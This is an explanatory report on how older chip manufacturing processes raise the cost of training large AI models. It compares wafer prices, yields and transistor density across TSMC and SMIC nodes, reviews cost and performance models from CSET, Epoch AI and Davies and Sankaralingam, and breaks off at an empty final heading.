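# What older chip manufacturing processes cost AI developers, and how much one generation matters for training the largest models

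## Process nodes, chip generations and the price of training compute

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Foundries, the factories that make them, introduce a new manufacturing process every two or three years. A chip made with an older process generally does less arithmetic per dollar and per watt than one made with the newest, so a developer that can only get older chips pays more for the same training run. How much more is hard to tell from the published figures. In one manufacturing cost model, the cost is 33 times as high, while in some comparisons of chips on sale in 2026 it is about the same.

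Estimates differ mostly because some measure the cost of making a chip, others the price a customer pays for it, and others the cost of an operating cluster, including networking and electricity. They also differ in whether they compare neighbouring generations or chips many years apart.

The size of the gap between two chips depends on what is measured and what prices are assumed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, compared Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, which the Chinese company Huawei scheduled for late 2026 and which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on an older process. The B300 has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic speed, but it costs about twice as much, roughly $40,000 against an assumed $20,000, so its lead per dollar shrinks to 3.4 times. The two may be tied on memory read speed per dollar. Huawei's chip has no authoritative price. If it cost $10,000, the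 B300's arithmetic lead per dollar would be 1.7 times, and if it cost $30,000, the lead would be 5.1 times. In practice Nvidia probably does better than the specifications suggest, because its more mature software keeps the chips busier.

### From wafer to chip

Fabrication begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The foundry builds transistors and wiring on it in layers, over hundreds of steps, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Another plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, the company's leading AI chip of 2022.

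Some of those dies do not work. The share that work, called the yield, depends heavily on die size, because a larger die has more area for a defect to land on. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A with no defects is roughly e^(−A×D). With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 45% of 800 mm² dies have no defects, against 67% of 400 mm² dies. At three times that defect density, the shares drop to 9% and 30%. Designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged part, so usable yields are higher than this simple model implies. The foundry's customer pays for the whole wafer, so the silicon cost of one working die is the wafer price divided by the number of working dies.

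Huawei's latest design is consistent with this arithmetic. The 910C, the company's most capable AI chip in 2025, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC's less mature production.

A finished AI chip also contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sit beside the computing dies in the same package. They store the model's numbers and feed them to the dies over thousands of very short wires. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, using their own manufacturing processes. A better process for the computing dies therefore leaves a large part of the chip's cost roughly unchanged.

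### What a new process node improves and what it makes dearer

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Foundries give nodes names such as 7nm or N3P, but the number no longer measures any physical feature of the transistor, so Epoch AI's hardware database records process size as "nominal".

A new node mainly improves transistor density. Dividing the transistor counts by the die areas given in Tirumala and Wong (2024), *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, shows the density of several generations of Nvidia chips. The V100 of 2017, on a 12nm process, has about 26 million transistors per square millimetre. The A100 of 2020, on a 7nm process, has about 65 million, and the H100, on a process called 4N, has about 98 million. Density matters because a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, cannot print a die much larger than 850 mm², and all three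 of these dies are above 800 mm². To get more arithmetic out of a die at that limit, a designer has to pack the transistors more tightly, run the die faster or improve its design.

Smaller transistors also need less energy to switch, so a designer can get lower power at the same speed or higher speed at the same power. The size of the gain depends on which two processes are compared, and some steps are tiny. For example, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC refined its 3nm process N3E into N3P. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, by Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the improvement at about 5% in speed, or 5–10% in power, with roughly 4% more density. A full step between nodes brings a much larger gain.

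However, advanced wafers cost more to process, and advanced chips cost more to design. Engineers lay out a chip for a particular node, so moving to a new one means redoing much of that work. According to IAPS, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. New processes also have early problems. Patel and colleagues reported in late 2025 that defects on N3P were declining more slowly than expected, and that some designers were reworking their chips to raise yield while others waited for the process to improve.

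Suppose a new node doubles transistor density and raises the wafer price by 50%, with no change in yield. Silicon then costs 25% less per transistor. The buyer of a whole chip would save a smaller percentage, because the memory and packaging cost the same as before.

An older node can be expensive when a foundry uses it to make denser chips than its machines were designed for. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its densest chips. SMIC instead exposes the same layer several times with older machines, a technique called multipatterning, which slows production and raises its cost. SMIC's N+3 process reaches 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P. A Chinese developer may therefore face a larger penalty than the density gap alone suggests, though how much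 larger depends on SMIC's yields.

### Chip generations

A chip generation is one of a designer's successive product families, such as Nvidia's Hopper (the H100 and H200) or Blackwell (the B200 and B300). A new generation often does not bring a new node.

Blackwell is the clearest example of a new chip generation without a major change in manufacturing process. Nvidia was unable to use TSMC's 3nm process for it, according to The Next Platform, and settled for a refined version of the 4nm process used for Hopper. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors to the H100's 80 billion, but they are split across two dies joined in one package, and each die has only 30% more transistors than the H100's. Power also rose, from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,000 for the B200, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. A developer who stayed on Hopper in 2025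 was therefore a full chip generation behind, but was using chips made with nearly the same process.

Google achieved a similar jump without a second die. Its TPU v6e has twice the peak speed of the earlier TPU v5p at significantly lower power, though both use the same TSMC process and a similar area of silicon, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). The gain came from a design change that quadrupled the size of the grids of arithmetic units that multiply matrices.

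Even a large step in manufacturing may not raise a chip's peak speed for every kind of arithmetic. Amazon made such a step when it moved from TSMC's 5nm process for Trainium2 to N3P for Trainium3. Peak speed doubled for developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic but stayed the same for those who train in 16-bit, although the newer chip's memory is also 70% faster.

The table below lists the chips that come up most often in this debate. The nodes for Nvidia's chips up to Blackwell come from Tirumala and Wong, and NVIDIA gives the same process for the whole Blackwell family. The entries for Rubin and the Ascend 950 come from Epoch AI, and those for the Google and Amazon chips come from the two SemiAnalysis articles. The years listed for the H200 and Trainium2 are the years they were announced. Amazon announced Trainium2 in November 2023 (TrendForce, 2024).

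| Chip | Designer | Year | Process node |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Nvidia | 2017 | TSMC 12nm |
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | TSMC N7 (7nm) |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 2022, 2023 | TSMC 4N |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 2024, 2025 | TSMC 4NP |
| Rubin | Nvidia | 2026 | TSMC N3P (3nm) |
| TPU v6e | Google | 2024 | TSMC N5 (5nm) |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 2023 | TSMC N5 (5nm) |
| Ascend 910B, 910C | Huawei | by 2023, 2025 | 7nm class, from SMIC and TSMC |
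| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 2026 | SMIC N+3 (5–7nm class) |

TSMC treats its 4nm processes as refinements of its 5nm process, so the H100, B300, TPU v6e and Trainium2 all belong to one manufacturing family. Nvidia's flagship chips stayed in that family from 2022 until Rubin. Chips in the family still differ widely in performance. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports that Trainium2 has two computing dies and a peak of 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 reaches about 990 trillion with one die.

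The 910C's price and speed are poor evidence of what Chinese factories could achieve alone, because many of its computing dies reportedly came from TSMC and a teardown found Korean memory in the package.

### Peak speed, number formats and utilisation

The usual measure of a chip is its peak operations per second, or FLOP/s, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The figure is useful only if it is given with a number format, which is the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Epoch AI estimates that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, but it also makes the arithmetic less precise.

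Designers can depart from that rule, and then the size of a generational gap depends on the format. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4 petaFLOPS in FP16 (one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second), 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in FP4 for training. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 in FP16 and 4.5 in FP8, so Rubin is 1.8 times as fast in FP16 and 3.9 times as fast in FP8. The comparison that opened this section also depends on the format. Epoch AI compared the B300 and the Ascend 950DT in FP4, where the B300 offers 3.4 times the performance per dollar. In FP8, at the same prices, it offers about 2.25 times.

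Vendors also quote "sparse" speeds, which double the headline figure by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training does not benefit from this, so all calculations in this section use "dense" peak speeds.

No training run reaches a chip's peak throughput, and the fraction it does achieve is called utilisation. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and software schedules the work imperfectly. Patel and colleagues suggest 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia hardware. Part of the shortfall arises because the advertised peak is too high. Even in tests designed only to maximise throughput, Hopper chips reached only about 80% of their stated peak and Blackwell chips between 70% and 80%, because they cannot draw enough power to hold the clock speed that the specification assumes. Google has had less reason to inflate its numbers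 because it built TPUs mostly for itself. Comparing peaks across companies can therefore overstate Nvidia's relative performance, although it can understate it when the other company has weak software, as Huawei does.

Price-performance, which is peak operations per second divided by purchase price, can improve even as chips become much more expensive. The H100 cost about $34,000 at release, six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 P100, but according to Epoch AI it provides seventeen times the computation per dollar. Epoch AI doesn't specify the number format for that ratio, and chips gained hardware for 8-bit arithmetic over that period, so some of the gain probably comes from a change of format.

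A chip's price also includes the seller's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after the cost of making the chip. A chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 has a gross margin of 75%. A company that designs its own chips, as Google and Amazon do, avoids much of that margin, so it can end up paying less for computing than a competitor that buys a better chip at full price.

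### How much training a budget buys

These quantities combine into one formula for the training compute C, the total number of operations that a budget buys:

C = (B / p) × F × u × T

B is the spending on chips and p is the price of each chip, so B / p is the number of chips. F is each chip's peak operations per second in the number format used for training, u is the utilisation, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

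A developer with $1 billion to spend on chips at $40,000 each could buy 25,000. If each chip performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second, about what a Blackwell chip offers, the cluster has a combined peak of 1.1 × 10²⁰. At 35% utilisation, slightly better than the rule of thumb, it performs 3.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. Over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Analysts often express the size of such a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance, which here is about 56,000.

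The $1 billion is the price of owning the cluster, and the run uses up only part of that value. Patel and colleagues give a GPU cluster an economic life of four to five years, of which 100 days is 5–7%. If the purchase price is spread evenly over that life, the chips for this run cost about $55–70 million. The purchase price limits how large a cluster a developer can assemble in a given year, while the spread-out cost is closer to what one model costs to train. The formula also omits networking, buildings and electricity, which can change a comparison between two chips if one needs more of these for the same work.

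The cost penalty is how many times more a developer with older chips pays for the same training compute than one with the newest chips. It can come from a higher price, lower peak performance or worse utilisation, which all affect C in the same way because C depends on them only through F × u / p. With a penalty of 1.5, which is about what one estimate for whole clusters suggests, the same billion dollars buys 3.4 × 10²⁶ / 1.5, or about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a third less than with the newest chips.

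The developer could make up the difference by spending $1.5 billion, or by running the original budget's cluster for 150 days instead of 100. Otherwise, it could wait until better chips or a larger budget made the full-sized run possible. This delay is the time lag, and its length depends on the penalty and on how fast chips improve and budgets grow.

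## Manufacturing cost models: what the same chip costs at successive nodes

*AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) presents the model behind the best-known estimates of what an older process costs. Khan and Mann worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They calculated what a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost to make and run at each TSMC node from 90nm (in mass production from 2003) to 5nm (from 2020).

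People still quote two ratios from this work, "at least 10 times" and "33 times", but both compare chips many years apart. The model gives much smaller differences between neighbouring nodes, and the last step, from 7nm to 5nm, does not reduce manufacturing cost.

### One chip, costed at every node

The reference chip is Nvidia's P100 of 2016, a 16nm graphics processor with 15.3 billion transistors on a 610 mm² die. According to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), Khan and Mann imagined a 5nm chip of the same area, which would hold 90.7 billion transistors, and then calculated what that many transistors would cost at every older node.

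At 16nm, that many transistors take up six times the area, about 3,600 mm². That is far above the limit for a single die, so the "same chip" at an older node is several chips. The comparison uses a fixed transistor count as a proxy for a fixed amount of arithmetic hardware. It excludes improvements in design, which in practice arrive alongside new nodes.

To model the wafer price, Khan and Mann estimated how much the foundry had invested in machines for each wafer it processes in a year, and how much of that investment depreciated in 2020. They then added the foundry's other costs and its markup. TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reproduces the results for the four newest nodes. The chips-per-wafer row below is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

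| | 16/12nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Foundry's investment per wafer of annual output | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Investment used up in 2020, per wafer | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Markup and all other costs | $2,990 | $4,498 | $7,016 | $12,753 |
| Wafer price | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
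| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Foundry price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

From 16nm to 10nm, the wafer price rises by 50% and the number of chips per wafer by 82%, so each chip costs 17% less. Moving to 7nm cuts the cost per chip by another 15%. From 7nm to 5nm, the wafer price rises by 82% but the number of chips per wafer by only 78%, so each chip costs $5 more.

Most of that last price jump reflects the age of the machines. Equipment for 5nm cost only 17% more per wafer than equipment for 7nm, but it was new in 2020 and losing value quickly. Depreciation that year was about 25% of the foundry's 5nm investment, compared with 16% at 7nm and 9% at 16nm. Other costs and markup are about three times depreciation at every node, so they magnify the difference. If the 5nm machines had depreciated at the 7nm rate, the wafer would have cost about $11,000 and the chip about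 $154, a third less than the 7nm chip.

5nm production has not become much cheaper with time, although TechSpot expected it to. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts a 2nm wafer above $30,000, roughly twice the price of a 5nm one. That implies about $15,000 for a 5nm wafer, years after the node's launch. TrendForce reported that TSMC was also planning single-digit percentage price increases in 2026 for everything from 7nm to 3nm. TSMC has little competition at these nodes, so it has little reason to pass on the savings from ageing equipment.

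The table also assumes the same yield, or share of working chips, at 16nm and 5nm, since the number of chips per wafer rises in exact proportion to transistor density. That may be reasonable for TSMC's mature processes, but it means the model can't be used to estimate costs at a foundry with poor yields.

### Design, packaging and electricity

The foundry's price is only part of a finished chip's cost. Leiphone reports that for a 5nm chip, Khan and Mann added $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, for a total of $426.

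The design cost per chip depends heavily on volume. International Business Strategies (IBS), a market research firm, estimated the cost of designing a 5nm chip at $476 million, against $62.9 million at 28nm. At $108 per chip, a designer would have to sell more than four million chips to recover $476 million. A designer who sold 500,000 would spend about $950 per chip on design, four times the price of the silicon, and might do better on an older node. Design costs have kept rising. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an IBS estimate of $725 million for a fairly large 2nm chip, including $314 million for software.

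Electricity makes a much bigger difference across the full range of nodes, because an AI chip in a data centre runs almost continuously. In its summary of the report, CSET attributes the penalty for using older AI chips mainly to their energy costs, and estimates that overall costs and slowdowns are at least ten times as great as with the newest chips.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, used the model to chart the cost of making the chip and operating it for three years. The total falls from more than $30,000 at 90nm to about $1,000 at 5nm. They plotted speed separately, so the dollar figures don't account for the older chip also being slower.

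### Where the headline ratios come from

The figure of 33 is the ratio between the two ends of that chart, 90nm and 5nm, which are eight steps and seventeen years apart. If every step had the same ratio, it would be about 1.55.

The other headline figure, from *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), is that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology, over a three-year life. The paper defines "state-of-the-art" broadly, as 16nm or below, which at the time covered four generations of process. Chips made at 16nm therefore counted as state-of-the-art in 2020, although they were three nodes behind the frontier. The ratio doesn't measure the gaps between those four generations, which are the gaps that matter to a developer choosing between recent chips.

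A rough calculation for the last step, from 7nm to 5nm, gives a much smaller number. TechSpot reports that a 5nm chip uses 30% less power than a 7nm chip of the same performance, so the 7nm chip uses 1.43 times as much electricity. Even if electricity were the entire cost, the 7nm chip would cost no more than 1.43 times as much. Production makes up about $430 of the $1,000 total at 5nm and costs almost the same at 7nm. The remaining $570 or so is electricity, which would rise to about $820 at 7nm. The older chip is therefore about a quarter more expensive to make and run, assuming design and packaging cost the same at both nodes.

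Later writers have often left out the node names. Vipra and West (2023) wrote in *Computational Power and AI* that a large AI model built on "trailing node" chips would be at least 33 times as expensive as one built on leading-node chips, but that figure is for 90nm chips. Nobody was proposing to train a large model on 90nm chips by then, and the obvious alternative for a developer without H100s was the A100, a 7nm chip.

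People were still citing the number in 2026. Buteau's *Compute Is Not a Commodity* quotes it from a paper by Wenqiang Lu and warns against treating it as a universal constant, because it depends on the reference design, how heavily the owner uses the chip, the price of electricity and the overhead of the data centre.

### Wafer prices and cost per transistor at 3nm and 2nm

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so all the figures after 2020 come from analysts and from press reports with unnamed sources. These figures agree fairly well for 2nm but much less for 3nm.

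In late 2025, TrendForce reported two accounts of the price gap between 3nm and 2nm wafers. EE Times put a 3nm wafer at around $20,000 and a 2nm wafer at least 50% higher, at $30,000 or more. Supply chain sources said 3nm wafers already sold for $25,000–27,000, so a 2nm wafer at about $30,000 cost only 10–20% more. Prices may have changed since. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) describes an expected increase of up to 15% in the second half of 2026 and possibly another 5–10% in 2027, because AI chip designers are now competing for 3nm capacity. If the higher starting price was right, a 15% increase would bring a 3nm wafer to $29,000–31,000, about the price quoted for 2nm a year earlier.

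The cost per transistor rises whenever the wafer price grows faster than transistor density. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reported that a 50% price increase would make 2nm the first major transition to raise the cost per transistor, while an increase well below 50% would not. The second claim looks too generous. If density improves by 15%, for example, a 50% price increase raises the cost per transistor by 30%, and an increase of 10–20% leaves it about level.

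The full title of Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates the end of falling costs much earlier, to 28nm, a decade before the article was published. This is hard to reconcile with Khan and Mann, whose cost for a fixed number of transistors drops by 30% between 16nm and 7nm. Their use of 2020 prices doesn't explain the conflict, because older equipment had lost much of its value by then, which makes older nodes look cheaper and the saving from newer ones smaller. Different assumptions about density or yield are a more likely cause.

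The boldest claim comes from *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), whose cost model puts a billion transistors on a large AI die at about $5.40 at TSMC's 5nm node and around $11 at A16, the 1.6nm-class process that follows 2nm. The cost stays roughly flat through 3nm and rises at 2nm, partly because factories become more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at 5nm and $28–30 billion at 2nm and A16, because the new transistor structure makes much of the existing equipment obsolete.

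Bajarin's 5nm figure is about twice that of Khan and Mann, whose $238 chip works out at $2.60 per billion transistors. Using figures from a real chip accounts for most of the difference. Khan and Mann assumed a higher transistor density than Nvidia reached with the H100. A wafer with 60 H100-sized dies, each with 80 billion transistors, holds 4.8 trillion transistors. At $16,988 per wafer, that is $3.50 per billion if every die works, and $5.40 if 65% do.

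The A16 estimate is less certain. Bajarin gives a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens and puts more weight on the direction than the level. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer, about three times the price of a 5nm wafer. At that price, the cost per transistor would be double that of 5nm if an A16 wafer had about 50% more working transistors. The actual increase depends on yields, and A16 is barely in production.

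Whether cost per transistor stays flat or rises at newer nodes, the silicon in a chip one node behind is no longer much more expensive per transistor than the silicon in the newest chip, and it may be cheaper. The newer node still offers lower power and more transistors in each package, and Bajarin argues that AI companies now choose chips based on throughput per watt and revenue per cluster. This reasoning applies to older nodes at TSMC, where the factories work well, but not to SMIC.

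### An older node without the newest lithography

SMIC gets fewer working transistors from each wafer than TSMC, because its process is less dense and a smaller share of its dies work. SMIC's N+3 process packs 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, against 224 million for TSMC's N3P. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives reported yields below 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC. Both figures are for 7nm processes, and yields vary with the design of the chip.

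The density gap will probably persist. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20%, while TSMC moves to A16 and keeps its lead of roughly two to one.

Density and yield enter the cost of a working transistor as follows:

cost per working transistor = W / (S × d × Y)

A working transistor costs W/(S × d × Y), where W is the wafer price, S the usable wafer area, d the transistor density and Y the yield. S is the same for both foundries, so it cancels out. If their wafers also cost the same, SMIC's transistors cost 3.6 times as much, because its lower density raises the cost by a factor of 224/113 = 1.98 and its lower yield by a further factor of 90/50 = 1.8.

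SMIC's wafers probably do not cost the same as TSMC's 3nm wafers, but there is no reliable public price for SMIC's. The next table shows how much this matters by giving SMIC's cost per working transistor as a multiple of TSMC's. It assumes that TSMC charges $25,000 for a 3nm wafer and achieves a 90% yield.

| SMIC wafer price | 30% yield | 50% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
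| $15,000 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| $25,000 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

A price near $10,000 would be close to Khan and Mann's 2020 estimate for a TSMC 7nm wafer. SMIC's costs are likely to be higher than TSMC's were, because it exposes many layers several times. The assumed 90% yield is too high for TSMC's N3P, because it comes from a mature 7nm process and N3P is newer. With a 60% yield at TSMC, every figure in the table would fall by a third. A silicon penalty of 1.5 to 3 times seems reasonable, though the true figure could be well above or below that range.

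Huawei's move from dies of about 665 mm² to dies of about 400 mm² can reduce this penalty. If half of the larger dies work, then under the simple formula in which defects fall at random, 66% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density, and the cost per working transistor would drop by about a quarter. If only 30% of the larger dies work, the yield rises to 48% and the cost drops by nearly two-fifths. But two small dies have 40% less area for arithmetic than two large ones, so Huawei has to join more of them to match a large chip.

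Subsidies make SMIC's true cost even harder to observe. Khan and Flynn calculated that state support for SMIC between 2014 and 2018 exceeded 40% of its revenue, compared with 1–3% for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. A low price from SMIC could mean that the state is paying for the wasted dies.

### From silicon cost to purchase price

All these models estimate the cost of making silicon, and buyers pay far more than that. At the model's 2020 wafer price, the silicon in a P100 costs about $56. Nvidia sold the chip for $5,700 at its release in 2016, according to Epoch AI. Khan and Mann's hypothetical 5nm chip, which has slightly more transistors than the H100, costs $426 to produce, while the H100 sold for about $34,000. The $426 excludes high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's profit.

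A markup over production cost greatly narrows the gap between old and new nodes. If a buyer pays $30,000 above production cost for each of the two chips at the ends of Khan and Flynn's chart, the lifetime totals become about $63,000 for the 90nm chip and $31,000 for the 5nm one. The older chip then costs about twice as much as the newer one, rather than 33 times as much. Electricity dominated the original comparison largely because the chips were so cheap.

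Poor yields also add little to Huawei's costs compared with the price of its chips. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 mm². If SMIC charges $15,000 per wafer and half the dies work, the two dies in an Ascend 950 cost Huawei about $430. At a 90% yield, they would cost about $240. The saving is less than 1% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the chip's price, although the higher yield would let SMIC produce 80% more working dies from the same number of wafers.

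## Performance models: how much of each chip's gain comes from the node

Manufacturing cost models estimate what transistors cost, but doubling a chip's transistors rarely halves the time needed to train a model. Comparing chips on sale doesn't isolate the node's effect either, because designers usually change much else at the same time. *Defying Moore* (Davies and Sankaralingam, 2025) tried to separate the node's effect from those other changes with a performance model. It estimates that moving a chip of fixed size from 7nm to 5nm makes it only 1.3 times as fast on language models. That is probably too low, because the model assumes slow memory for the newer chips. The study's measurements suggest the 5nm chip could be up to 1.9 times as fast.

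The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Karthikeyan Sankaralingam is a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Michael Davies was his doctoral student there. Sankaralingam founded a chip startup and led the design of a specialised 16nm chip, so he had already chosen to rely on design rather than newer nodes. Nvidia says Davies joined the company in July 2024, and *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) lists both men at its research division.

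### Splitting the work into three parts

Davies and Sankaralingam sorted a workload's operations by what limits their speed. Compute-bound operations, such as multiplying two large matrices, keep the arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth-bound operations, such as adding two long lists of numbers, mostly wait for data from memory. Latency-bound operations, such as looking up scattered entries in a table, keep neither the arithmetic units nor the memory busy, because each small step can start only after the previous one finishes.

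They then estimated how much a new node speeds up each part and combined the results using Amdahl's law. The law states that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took:

speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

Each r is the share of the original running time spent on compute-bound, bandwidth-bound or latency-bound operations, and each s is how many times faster those operations become.

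From 12nm to 3nm, about 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit in the same area, and each runs 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. High-bandwidth memory comes from other factories, and a designer can attach it to a chip made on either node, so memory speed stays the same and s_bw is 1. Latency-bound operations speed up somewhat with larger caches and extra circuitry. If their speed grows with the square root of the increase in circuitry, s_l is about 2.6.

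For example, suppose a language-model job takes 100 seconds at 12nm. Using the study's shares, 64 of those seconds are compute-bound, 26 are bandwidth-bound and 10 are latency-bound. At 3nm the compute-bound part takes 4.4 seconds and the latency-bound part 3.9, but the bandwidth-bound part still takes 26. The whole job takes about 34 seconds, so it runs 2.9 times as fast. Even if the compute-bound part took no time, the job would run only 3.3 times as fast.

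| | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on language models, 12nm = 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Speed on language models, 7nm = 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.45 |

Moving from 5nm to 3nm improves performance by a factor of only 1.1. Davies and Sankaralingam contrast their total factor of 2.9 with the factor of eight that three doublings under Moore's law would give.

If these figures are right, a 5nm die offers little or no more performance per dollar of silicon than a 7nm die. The article puts the price of a 5nm wafer 25% above that of a 7nm wafer, which offsets nearly all of a 1.3-fold gain. At Khan and Mann's wafer prices, which differ by 82%, the 7nm die does more work per dollar of silicon. But silicon is a small part of a finished chip's price, so the difference in speed matters more to a developer than the difference in wafer prices.

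### Checking the formula against real chips

To test the formula, Davies and Sankaralingam compared its predictions with measured speeds on Nvidia's 12nm V100 and 7nm A100. On BERT, a 2018 language model with a structure similar to later ones, the formula predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast, and it was 2.1 times as fast. The largest error was for a recommendation system that spends most of its time on latency-bound operations, where the formula predicted a speedup of 1.8 and the measured speedup was 1.2. For the other four workloads, the predictions were within about 0.3 of the measured speedups.

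This is good evidence for the way the formula combines the three parts, but it doesn't test the estimates of what a node contributes. The study's test used the A100's actual advantages over the V100, about 2.5 times in peak arithmetic and 1.7 times in memory speed. The node model would have assumed 3.4 times the peak arithmetic and no change in memory speed. Those assumptions also give the measured speedup of 2.1 on BERT, but only because overestimating the arithmetic gain offsets underestimating the memory gain.

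### What happens with faster memory

The model holds memory speed constant, which is a sensible way to exclude a gain that the node did not cause. Fixing it at the level of a 12nm chip is a problem, though, because the hypothetical chip then spends about 70% of its time on bandwidth-bound operations at 5nm and about 75% at 3nm.

Designers avoid building such unbalanced chips by adding faster memory. When running BERT, the A100 spent 17% of its time on bandwidth-bound operations, down from 25% on the V100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.4 years, while memory size and speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

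A developer comparing 7nm and 5nm chips would want to start from the A100 with its actual memory. On BERT, the A100 spent 73% of its time on compute-bound operations, 17% on bandwidth-bound ones and 9% on latency-bound ones. With these shares, the study's own node factors and unchanged memory, the formula gives a speedup of 1.9 instead of 1.3 for the move to 5nm, and 2.6 instead of 1.45 for the move to 3nm.

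The figure of 2.9 for the full step from 12nm to 3nm isn't a firm ceiling either. The formula needs the compute-bound share on the 12nm chip, but the 64% used comes from a hypothetical 3nm chip. The measured breakdown for the V100, a 12nm chip, gives 3.2, even with memory speed fixed.

Other assumptions make the newer node look better than it is. The model includes the full increase in clock speed that faster transistors allow, but a large chip may not have enough power to run that fast. *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing* (Shalf, 2025) points out that transistors become more efficient as they shrink but wires do not, so moving data is starting to use more energy than computing with it. With no increase in clock speed, the modeled gain from 7nm to 5nm falls from 1.9 to about 1.55.

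The study also covers training on a single machine, whereas the largest models need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. It cites an estimate that perfect communication would improve performance by 10–40%, which implies that chips spend roughly 9–29% of their time communicating. A new node for the computing dies doesn't speed up the network. If communication takes a fifth of the time, the 1.9x gain falls to 1.6x, or to 1.4x if clock speeds don't rise either.

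BERT is also tiny by current standards. Larger models multiply larger matrices, which takes more arithmetic for each number read from memory, so they probably benefit more from a new node. A gain of 1.4 to 1.9 times seems reasonable for the step from 7nm to 5nm, for dies of equal size with the same memory.

### A 12nm design that exists only in simulation

*Defying Moore* makes the more ambitious claim that a better design can make up for an old node entirely. Davies and Sankaralingam designed a 12nm chip called Galileo, a grid of simple cores with wide arithmetic units. It leaves out graphics-processor hardware that is unnecessary for AI, and its cores pass data to one another to avoid fetching it repeatedly from memory.

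They simulated two versions. The smaller one has about the same peak speed as the A100 on a die about 40% smaller (498 mm²), and trains 2.2 times as fast on average across a standard set of benchmarks. The larger one uses the maximum die area and is 1.1 times as fast as an H100 on average.

The second result is weaker than it looks. The H100 in the comparison is a 350-watt card with a peak of 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the 700-watt version reaches 989 trillion. Galileo also performs worse than the 350-watt card on BERT training, the benchmark closest to training a large language model. Davies and Sankaralingam attribute that gap to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12nm chip could also adopt. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't simulate a 12nm chip using 8-bit arithmetic.

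Galileo's larger version has 32 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB, so a developer would have to split a large model across more chips. The simulation also assumes software that uses the hardware well, and the article describes software as a major hurdle for new designs. The results suggest that graphics processors have a lot of room for improvement, but they are weak evidence that a 12nm chip could match an H100 in a large training run.

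### Real chips, one die at a time

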